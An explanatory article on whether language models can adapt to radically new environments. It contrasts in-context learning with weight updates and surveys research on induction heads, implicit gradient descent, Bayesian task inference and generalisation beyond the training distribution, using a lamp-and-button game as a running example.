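# Can language models adapt to radically new environments? Learning in context, learning in weights, and learning in brains

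## What does it mean for a language model to adapt to a new environment?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do "agents", which use a model to write software, operate a computer or play a game over many steps. A system's environment is whatever it observes and acts on, together with the rules that determine how the environment responds. The environment could be a person in a conversation, a company's code, a video game or a laboratory instrument.

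A language model can adapt in two ways to an environment that differs from those in its training. It can use information about the environment in the text it is working from, or developers can train it further, which changes its weights.

### Tokens, weights, activations and context

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer first adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position (attention) and then transforms each vector separately. The model then uses the final vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

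A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input. Modern models have between a billion and a trillion weights, according to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), which describes language models as dynamical systems. Activations are the temporary values that the network computes from its current input, including the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Asking a different question changes the activations but not the weights.

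The context window limits how much a model can take into account at one time, including text, images and its earlier outputs. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot".

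A little notation makes the two routes to adaptation easy to tell apart. Write θ for the weights and c for the contents of the context window. The model computes

p_θ(x | c),

the probability that the next token is x, given c. New behaviour can come from a change in c or from a change in θ.

### When the weights change

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network works through a huge body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program measures the error with a loss,

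L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The program then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most of a model's knowledge and general ability comes from repeating this step many times.

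Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Real training runs have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to long contexts, followed by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

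Developers save copies of the weights during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document published with the model, calls these copies "snapshots" and reports test results for the final one unless it specifies otherwise. A released model is normally one such snapshot, and its weights do not change while people use it. In brains, by contrast, the connections between neurons keep changing throughout life.

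Models are frozen before release largely because of testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the current cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model ensures that users get the same one that was evaluated. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to update released models, identifies the main drawback of such updates as lost certification rather than computing time, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one particular set of weights.

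Further training can also damage a model. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply after training on later ones. The Oxford initiative points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so an update could erode that too. And if every conversation changed the weights, users could change a model's behavior however they liked. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, gives the example of bad actors making a model racist.

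Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they deploy it, but they can keep updating them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes a system that uses its users' interactions to produce a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, every five hours. Even this system keeps the weights fixed while it collects each round of data, and computes the next checkpoint afterward.

### One game, two routes

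In a small invented game, three lamps stand in a row above a red, a green and a blue button. All the lamps start off. Each button flips certain lamps, turning lit ones off and unlit ones on. The player has to get all three lamps on in as few presses as possible, without knowing which lamps each button flips. Red flips lamps 1 and 2, green flips lamps 2 and 3, and blue flips only lamp 3.

A model plays a first round. It presses red, and lamps 1 and 2 come on. It presses green, and lamp 2 goes off and lamp 3 comes on. It presses blue, and lamp 3 goes off, leaving only lamp 1 lit. These three results are enough to work out the wiring. The model presses green again and wins the round in four presses. The lamps reset, but the record of the first round is still in the context window, and from it the model can work out that red and blue together flip every lamp exactly once. It wins the second round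 in two presses.

This is in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour that comes from the contents of the context window, with no change to the weights. Picking up a task this way is usually called in-context learning. In the notation above, c has grown by a few lines and θ is unchanged. The improvement still depends on earlier training, which produced weights that can use such a record.

When the session ends and the context is cleared, the model retains nothing from the game. A new session starts with only the description of the game, so the model has to try out the buttons again. A copy of the record may remain on a server, but it doesn't affect the model until someone puts it back into the context.

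Developers can instead train the model on records of the game. They might fine-tune it on winning rounds, so that each update raises the probability of "red" and then "blue" after the description of the game. Or they might use reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for fewer presses. One record of four presses would normally shift the weights very little, so they would use many rounds or repeat the same ones. They then clear the context, so the model has no record of earlier rounds. If the training worked, the model, which now has weights θ′, presses red and then blue on its first attempt.

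The difference between θ and θ′ is what remains in this case. It persists through every later session and affects everyone who uses the new snapshot, and it is harder to inspect than a record. Training on winning rounds alone might have taught the model how the buttons are wired, or only to press red and then blue. The two look identical until somebody rewires the buttons. Training may also have changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

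Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also separated context from weights, on a much larger scale, with CL-bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks. Each task comes with a document that contains the new information needed to solve it. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. When the researchers withheld the documents from a model, it solved less than 1%, so the successes depended on information in the context.

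### External notes and the harness

A language model can press a button only through a harness, the software around the model that gives it observations, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and passes its requests to the right tools. In the lamp game, the harness would describe the lamps in text, run the model, find the name of a button in the output, press that button and add the result to the context.

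In a long task, the record of the session outgrows the context window, and the harness has to shorten it. One common method is compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the original record. This can lose details. The complete log may still exist outside the window, as it does in Anthropic's system, where the harness can fetch parts of it back.

A model can also write external notes, files that outlast the session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete such files. After the second round of the lamp game, a model might write: "Red flips 1 and 2, green flips 2 and 3, blue flips 3." If the harness puts that line into the context of the next session, the model can immediately win in two presses. Without it, the model starts from scratch. Transformer compares this condition to that of the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on written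 clues.

External notes are a third element that stores information outside the weights, but they affect the model's output only when they are read back into c. How much they help depends on their content. A note that reads "press red, then blue" is enough for the same starting position but useless if lamp 2 is already lit. Notes can also come from a different model. In one test in the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave each model eight reports of Mythos Preview's earlier attempts at a task, along with their scores, and told it to improve on them.

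How easily someone can remove information also depends on where it is stored. A user can delete a harmful or mistaken note, but the Oxford initiative observes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

The harness can affect results in less obvious ways. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they had the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed. A test of adaptation therefore measures a model together with a harness. A poor score may come from weights that cannot support the task, or from a harness that discarded an observation the model needed.

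### How new is "radically new"?

Almost every prompt is new in the sense that nobody has typed exactly those words before. At the other extreme, an environment might have nothing in common with the training data. We can distinguish four grades of novelty.

| Grade | What is new | In the lamp game | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New instance | Only the particulars of a known kind of task | New wiring, after training on thousands of lamp puzzles | A chess position that nobody has reached before |
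| 2. New combination | The arrangement of parts that are each familiar | The player must use the lamps to spell a word in Morse code | The legal system of an invented country |
| 3. Changed behaviour | Familiar symbols or objects follow different rules | The display reports lit lamps as "off" and dark lamps as "on" | Chess in which bishops move like rooks |
| 4. New concepts | Regularities that no concept in the training data captures | The lamps respond to a quantity that no text has ever described | Quantum entanglement, for a model trained only on texts from before 1800 |

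A new instance typically lies within the training support, the set of tasks or situations to which the training data give nonzero probability. The other grades go beyond it. A new combination requires the model to combine things it has only encountered separately. Changed behaviour adds interference, because the weights favour the old rule while the context gives a new one. New concepts are harder still, since the model would have to form a concept that was missing from its training.

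The line between new combinations and new concepts is debatable. Any rule that a person can write down consists of words and mathematics, and the training data contain plenty of both, so one could argue that every test humans can design is at most a new combination. But the number of steps from known parts to a new concept also matters, and it may be very large. Much of the algebra and probability behind quantum theory was available well before 1900, but physicists did not arrive at the theory until the 1920s, after many puzzling experiments.

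CL-bench shows how easily the grades get mixed together. It describes the knowledge in its documents as absent from pretraining, and the result without the documents largely supports this. But an invented legal system still has statutes, precedents and courts, so it is a new combination of familiar parts. Other documents alter historical events or scientific definitions, and those belong with changed behaviour. Some tasks ask the model to find a law in new experimental data, such as measurements of electrons spiralling in a magnetic field, but the physics is already in textbooks. Success on such tasks would show that a model can take in new facts and rules from its context, but it would be little evidence that the model can learn new concepts.

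People who disagree about whether language models can adapt often mean different things by "new environment". One person watches a model read the manual of an unfamiliar machine and operate it correctly, and concludes that models can handle new environments. Another replies that models never get beyond their training data. Both can be right, because the first has seen a model handle a new combination of familiar concepts, while the second may be thinking of environments that require new concepts.

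Separately, an environment can be non-human, meaning that its regularities are not those of human life or human writing. The lamp game is still a human environment, however strange its wiring, because buttons, lamps, turns and goals all come from human life. A simulated world with randomly generated laws, no lasting objects and no familiar notion of space would come much closer to being non-human.

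Many real environments are partly human and partly non-human. In another test from the Claude Opus 5 system card, models received RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. They had to predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The sequences were unpublished, and chemistry, not human custom, links them to their scores. But the task is only partly non-human, because people have written a great deal about RNA and about fitting models to data. A non-human setting also doesn't have to be radically new. For a model trained on millions of RNA sequences with the same kind of measurement, further sequences would be new instances of a known task.

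## How can a model learn from its context while its weights stay fixed?

When a language model wins its second round of the lamp game faster than its first, it is using the same weights with a longer context. The weights work like a fixed set of instructions, and the context supplies the data. Researchers have worked out what those instructions are for some very small transformers, but only partly for large language models.

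### Attention as weighted lookup

Attention is the only step in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, so all in-context learning depends on it. At each position, the attention layer multiplies the token's vector e by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer matches a position's query against the keys to determine how much of each value that position receives.

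To update position j, the layer compares the query q_j with the key of each position i up to that point. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two long vectors point in similar directions. The layer then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 (a "softmax") and uses them to mix the values:

a_ji = exp(k_i · q_j) / Σ_m exp(k_m · q_j)

e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i a_ji v_i.

Here P is another weight matrix, and the formula leaves out a scaling constant. Each layer contains several of these units, called attention heads, each with its own matrices.

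This is like looking up a word in a dictionary, except that the result is a blend of all the entries, weighted by how well each one matches. The matrices are weights, while the numbers a_ji are activations, which differ from one context to the next.

### Induction heads

The best understood form of in-context learning is copying. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvex Quill, and later the word "Zorvex" appears again. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to predict "Quill", if we treat each name as one token:

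1. At the position of "Quill", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and copies in the information that "Zorvex" came first.
2. When "Zorvex" reappears, an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Zorvex". The key at "Quill" fits.
3. The induction head copies the value from that position, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

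A model with only one layer cannot do this, because the induction head needs information that the previous-token head has already put in place.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads in 34 transformers over the course of training. The heads form abruptly early in training, just as the model gets much better at using its context. They also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so they apply a general procedure rather than memorised word pairs. The researchers proposed that induction heads, including "fuzzy" ones that match similar as well as identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They had strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational evidence for large models.

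Disabling induction heads is one way to test whether they cause in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this test on models predicting invented token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did far worse than it had with them. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

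Copying by induction heads matters less when a model has to pick up a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with "function-vector heads" in 12 models. A function vector is a pattern of activations that represents a task, such as translating into French. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. Each model received ten worked examples and a new question. Disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact lowered it about as little as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights.

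The two studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in all but the smallest models, this measure depends more on induction heads, while accuracy on new tasks depends on function-vector heads. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happens, so copying may be a step toward something more abstract. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, induction becomes more complex in larger models but still relies on retrieving tokens by matching earlier sequences.

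### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Copying cannot produce an answer that appears nowhere in the context. Suppose a model sees the input-output pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to give the output for 3. The answer is 6, because each output is twice its input, but 6 does not appear in the context.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a transformer could work it out. They proposed that a forward pass, meaning one run through the layers, can imitate gradient descent on the examples in the context.

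We can start with ordinary gradient descent. The function to fit is ŷ = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. The loss over the two examples is

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²],

and its slope is 5w − 10. At w = 0 the slope is −10, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 1.0. The prediction for an input of 3 is now 3.0.

Linear attention reaches the same number without storing a w. It is a simplified attention that uses the dot products directly and skips the softmax. Let each example's input be its key, its output be its value, and the new input 3 be the query. With a scaling factor of 0.1, the layer computes

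0.1 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 0.1 × 30 = 3.0.

The two results agree because both methods do the same arithmetic in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight, 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1.0, and then multiplies it by 3. Attention multiplies each example by 3 and then adds the results.

A second step of gradient descent gives a weight of 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. Attention requires a second layer to do this. The first layer has also subtracted the first step's predictions from the example outputs, leaving 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The second layer therefore adds 0.1 × [(1 × 3) × 1 + (2 × 3) × 2] = 1.5 to the earlier prediction, bringing it to 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6, but a model with few layers stops short of it.

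A step size of 0.2 would have given 6 immediately. But it would overshoot on examples with larger inputs, and the weights contain a single step size, which is used for every task. Training can only set it to a value that works well on average. The weights also determine what kind of function the layer can fit, which here is a straight line through zero.

This construction proves that a transformer can imitate gradient descent. To test whether training produces this behavior, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of random regression tasks, typically with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched those the researchers had worked out by hand. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer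 and gradient descent made the same kind of errors. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

They also tried the more realistic case in which inputs and outputs are separate tokens. A two-layer model learned to merge each input with its output in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. The first layer merges them by copying, much as a previous-token head does, so gradient descent in the forward pass may build on the same parts as induction.

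The match is exact only for linear attention. Standard softmax attention uses weights that add up to 1, so a head that returned a weighted average of the example outputs could only give a value between 2 and 4. In experiments, agreement was still good with softmax attention but weaker than with linear attention, and the models were small and trained only on regression.

The evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent is weaker for language models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, examples in its context and compared the effect with that of gradient descent. The two methods responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent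 Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent ignores order only if it processes all the examples at once, and that it can process them one at a time instead. This reply doesn't explain the difference in output probabilities.

Transformers can carry out gradient descent on their context, and small ones trained on regression tasks do so. Nobody has shown that a large language model does this when it works out the wiring of the lamp game. Other explanations are still possible, including a Bayesian one in which the model uses the examples to infer which task it has been given.

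### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that does not depend on regression. A transformer block is an attention layer followed by a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The paper shows that if you remove the context, you can change the MLP's weights so that the block still gives exactly the same output.

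Let x be the current token and C the context before it. Write A(C, x) for the attention layer's output with the context and A(x) for its output without it. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W. If T_W is the whole block, then

T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x), where

ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

The proof starts by multiplying ΔW by A(x), which gives W[A(C, x) − A(x)] because the remaining factors cancel. Adding W A(x) gives (W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(C, x), so the rest of the MLP receives the same input either way. For example, if W = 4, A(x) = 2 and A(C, x) = 3, the first step with the context gives 4 × 3 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2, so the altered weight without the context gives 6 × 2 = 12.

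For vectors, ΔW is a rank-one matrix. It changes the layer's response only to the part of an input that lies along A(x). It is also the smallest matrix that makes the two computations match at this point.

The theorem makes few assumptions. A(x) must not be zero, and the network after the attention layer must begin with a matrix multiplication. The formula above leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output in real transformers. With them, the match also requires changing a constant vector that the block adds to its output. The researchers proved this version for any number of stacked blocks.

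The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from its context. It is therefore another way to describe what a context does, but it can't explain why some networks learn from context and others don't. A further result, that the successive changes to W follow a form of gradient descent as the block reads more tokens, has the same limit. The researchers point out that any series of additions can take this form with a suitable choice of loss.

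They trained a ten-layer transformer on regression tasks with linear functions, then compared its outputs with examples in context to its outputs with altered weights and no examples. The results agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms that the algebra holds despite rounding errors. A more informative test showed that, in this model, reading examples resembled training on them. When they fine-tuned the trained transformer's MLP weights on the same examples, error on new inputs fell in much the same way as it did with the examples in context. The fine-tuning also changed the weights in a direction similar to that of the alterations in the first test.

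Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the theorem to the designs of current language models and tested it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, the prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, altered the weights according to their formulas, and got the same tokens. At the lower numerical precision common in practice, only 87.5% of Gemma's tokens matched at first, but all of them matched with a more stable version of the formula. The equivalence is therefore exact for real language models too, but they caution that it does not show that a transformer actually runs such a learning algorithm.

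Unlike a fine-tuning update, ΔW depends on the current token x, so the researchers had to recompute it for every token. In general, no single change to the weights exactly reproduces the effect of a context, though Dherin and colleagues could approximate such a change in a one-layer model by averaging over many inputs. ΔW also vanishes when the context is removed, because A(C, x) is then the same as A(x).

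### Representations that take on a structure from the context

These accounts describe what a model does with examples, but we can also look at what happens to the vectors that represent the words. Normally these reflect what the words mean in the training data, so the vector for "apple" lies close to the one for "orange". In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a context could rearrange these vectors.

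In one experiment, researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They made a long list of words by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one and writing down the word in each. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, received only this list and had to continue it. Its next word was correct if it was next to the list's last word on the grid.

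After enough steps, the model put most of its probability on valid neighbours. The researchers also averaged the activations for each word in a late layer and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. The plot had no clear pattern when the context was short, but it took on the shape of the grid as the context grew. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a late one.

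To measure the rearrangement, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ_ij A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

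They also tested a case of what the previous section called changed behaviour by putting the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual order still dominated the model's activations, and the new order appeared only in weaker directions. With enough context, though, the model's predictions followed the new order.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 reply in ICLR Blogposts, offers a simpler explanation. Any word that has followed "apple" in the walk must be its neighbour, so the model can get the right answer by copying a word that followed "apple" earlier. Previous-token heads could also produce the map as a side effect, since they mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. In a test with 16 random vectors, adding to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to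 make the grid appear.

The reply tests this by disabling heads in the same model:

| Heads disabled | Probability on valid neighbours | Map of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

In the third row, the map remains but most of the ability is lost, so the map alone is not enough to do the task. But previous-token heads are active from the start of the list, so the reply cannot explain why the grid appears only much later.

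Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that models both copy from the context and represent its whole structure. They gave a model a mix of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. The model's activations represented the grid and the ring at the same time, in separate directions. The researchers would expect copying alone to produce a single blend. Adding the difference between the average grid and ring activations to the model's activations also shifted its predictions toward the grid.

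Some of their evidence is less convincing. When they transplanted activations from a grid walk into a run on a ring walk, the model favoured grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring walk. But the activations may have carried over successors that the model had copied from the grid walk. In another test the ring became easier to see as the context grew, but a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen. Context clearly reshapes a model's representations, but how much the model relies on the new shape is still unsettled.

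### What written reasoning adds to a forward pass

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Many current models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the context, where later forward passes can build on it.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies how a transformer with one layer of linear attention solves linear regression from examples in its context. The model must output the hidden weights that link the examples' inputs to their outputs. The paper proves that the model can do no better than a single step of gradient descent if it outputs the answer immediately, but that it can take many steps and recover the weights almost exactly if it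 generates intermediate estimates and uses each one to compute the next.

In our example, such a model would apply the same layer at each step, writing 1.0, then 1.5, then 1.75. After ten steps it would have 1.998 and would predict about 5.99 for an input of 3.

Huang and colleagues trained their model on correct sequences of estimates, so their result shows that writing lets a model take more steps, but not that it will discover a good procedure on its own. Writing can also make a structure in the context easier to use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that long written reasoning partly compensates for models' failure to use such representations.

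## How far from its training can in-context adaptation take a model?

A model uses the weights produced by training to process its context, so training may also limit what the model can learn from that context. According to one influential theory, examples in the context can only help a model choose among tasks that appeared in its training. Models can go somewhat further than this, but how far depends on what the new task has in common with those in training.

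### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this Bayesian account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. When a prompt contains worked examples, the model uses the same ability to infer which task they share and continues accordingly.

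Let π(t) be the prior probability of task t, which is roughly how common the task was in training. After n examples, the probability of t is proportional to

π(t) × p(example 1 | t) × … × p(example n | t).

The model then averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a model has learned two rules for completing lists of countries and cities. In its training data, 99% of these lists paired countries with their capitals, and 1% paired them with their largest cities. The prompt now pairs Brazil with São Paulo, Canada with Toronto and Australia with Sydney. People sometimes mistake these cities for capitals, so the lists of capitals contain a few errors. Assume, therefore, that each pair is only ten times as likely under the largest-city rule as under the capital rule.

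| Examples seen | Odds of the rare rule against the common one | Probability of the rare rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

The odds are about even after two examples and about 10 to 1 after three. But a prior of zero stays at zero, whatever we multiply it by. If no training list paired countries with their oldest cities, no number of examples would lead this model to that rule. It would settle on the known rule that fitted the examples best.

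Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset, where both transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network, without attention) learned in context. As with large language models, the networks' accuracy depended on the order of the examples, and they sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. These results show that inferring a hidden task can produce in-context learning, but not that large models learn in context this way.

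The account also implies that examples help only if they separate the candidate rules. Pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris would have left the odds above unchanged, because each city is both its country's capital and its largest city. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had two Qwen3 models name the sport associated with a country. The models were right 56% and 60% of the time when given eight examples that pointed clearly to one rule, such as distinctive national sports, but only 16% and 20% of the time when the eight examples fitted several rules.

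### What rarity costs

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, calculated how much harder it is to pick out a rare task. They considered an ideal Bayesian predictor that has seen T examples of a task θ*. Its expected error, measured as the distance between the tasks it considers likely and the true one, is at most

(C / T) × log(1/π(θ*)),

plus a term that shrinks as T grows and hardly depends on the prior. C is a constant set by the measure of distance.

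Because of the logarithm, a task with a prior of one in a million needs only about three times as many examples as a task with a prior of one in a hundred. In the example with cities, the rarer task would take six pairs instead of two to bring the odds to about even. The bound still grows without limit as the prior approaches zero. A sharper version of the theorem covers a prior of exactly zero, where the error no longer vanishes with more examples.

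One way to prepare a model for unusual tasks is therefore to train it on a heavy-tailed distribution, in which such tasks are more common. Azizian and Hasan tried this with transformers that learned linear regression from up to 64 examples in context, using training distributions with the same variance but different tails. They then tested the models on tasks increasingly far from the centre of the training distribution. Training on a normal distribution, which had the lightest tails, worked best near the centre, but the heavy-tailed distributions did better further out.

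That was with an unlimited supply of training tasks. When the researchers limited the number of tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage, as a second theorem in the paper predicts. A model needs many more tasks to learn from a distribution in which much of the variety comes from rare cases. Models also needed more tasks when the data depended strongly on earlier data. Cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for one set of processes with long memory, but hardly changed it for processes with shorter memory.

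All these training distributions gave every possible task at least a tiny probability. The regression experiments can therefore show how a trained network handles rare tasks, but not how it handles tasks whose prior is zero.

### Crossing the edge of the training support

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used a sharply bounded set of training tasks. Each task was a linear function y = w · x with ten inputs, where w was a vector of length 1, and so a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole, meaning the vectors within an angle φ of it. The researchers trained 12 small transformers with caps from 15° up to the whole sphere, gave each up to 50 examples in context, and tested them on tasks from all over the sphere.

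An ideal Bayesian predictor considers only tasks inside the cap, so when given a task outside it, the predictor can at best choose the nearest task inside. Transformers trained on small caps also did badly outside them, although those trained on caps of 45° or more showed some ability there. Once the cap reached about 120°, models did about equally well on every part of the sphere, including tasks almost opposite the pole, where they beat the ideal Bayesian predictor. This was possible only because training had not made them ideal Bayesian predictors.

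The models with large caps performed much like ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function to data. Least squares works for any w, whether or not it appeared in training. Models with small caps learned a more specialised method. They beat least squares within their cap when they had only a few examples, because training had already narrowed down the likely values of w. This narrow training also made them worse on tasks outside the cap.

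The threshold stayed near 120° in models with two, three and ten layers. It rose to about 135° when the researchers added noise to the outputs or switched to a classification task. For nonlinear functions, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the tasks. Among a further 480 models, those trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed even on new tasks inside the cap.

So a real network can sometimes adapt to tasks that had a prior of zero in training, but these models did not go very far beyond their training. A cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so they had trained on most of the possible tasks. In three dimensions the same cap covers only 75%, yet the threshold was almost the same, which suggests that the range of directions matters more than the share of tasks. The unseen tasks were also still linear functions. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier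 work in which transformers largely failed on new kinds of function, and on linear tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

### Unseen tasks made of familiar steps

A model may also reach an unseen task by breaking it into steps that it has seen. Tong and colleagues analysed this case. Suppose a plan has K steps, each of them a task within the training support, and the prompt gives N examples of every step. The probability that the final answer is wrong is then at most

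Σ_k (β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k).

The exponential term is the chance of misidentifying step k. When the examples clearly separate that step from other tasks, α_k is larger and the term falls faster. The constant β_k reflects how hard the step is to identify in the first place, and ε_k is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. The errors add up, so if three steps fail 1%, 1% and 5% of the time, the whole plan fails at most 7% of the time, mostly because of the third step.

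The researchers tested this with arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. They trained small transformers on three separate tasks: add 1, double, and subtract 3. The target was 2x − 1, which never appeared in training but results from doing the three tasks in order. Starting from 5, the steps give 6, then 12, then 9. They also tried another three-step plan that computes 2x − 1: first add 2, then double and subtract 2 in a single step, then subtract 3. The first two steps of this plan were not in the training data.

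| Method | Error with 1 example | Error with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 96% | 97% |
| Plan with familiar steps | 46% | 0.8% |
| Plan of equal length with two unfamiliar steps | 88% | 90% |

A random guess among 17 numbers is wrong 94% of the time, so the models learned nothing useful about the target when they had to answer directly. The third row shows that writing out intermediate results works only if the steps are familiar.

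A second experiment tested the language model Llama-3.2-3B on seven-digit addition. One plan split off the last digit, leaving a six-digit sum and a one-digit sum, both of which the model had been trained to do. The model was much more accurate with this plan than when it answered directly. Another plan split off the millions and relied on operations the model had not been trained to do. With that plan, the model often did worse than with no plan.

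In each case the researchers supplied the plan for breaking the task into steps. The result explains how a model can carry out an unfamiliar task once it has a suitable plan, but in a new environment the model has to find the plan itself. This is easy in the lamp game, because comparing the lamps before and after each press is an obvious and familiar step. An environment that requires new concepts may not allow any plan made of familiar steps.

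Tong and colleagues also tested familiar tasks in unfamiliar notation. They showed a large Qwen3 model sums in which "×" always meant addition. At first the model gave the correct answer a low probability, but its confidence recovered with more examples. When the symbol for addition changed at random between "×", "/" and "−", confidence was still low and unstable even after 50 examples. A model can thus get used to a changed rule if the change is consistent.

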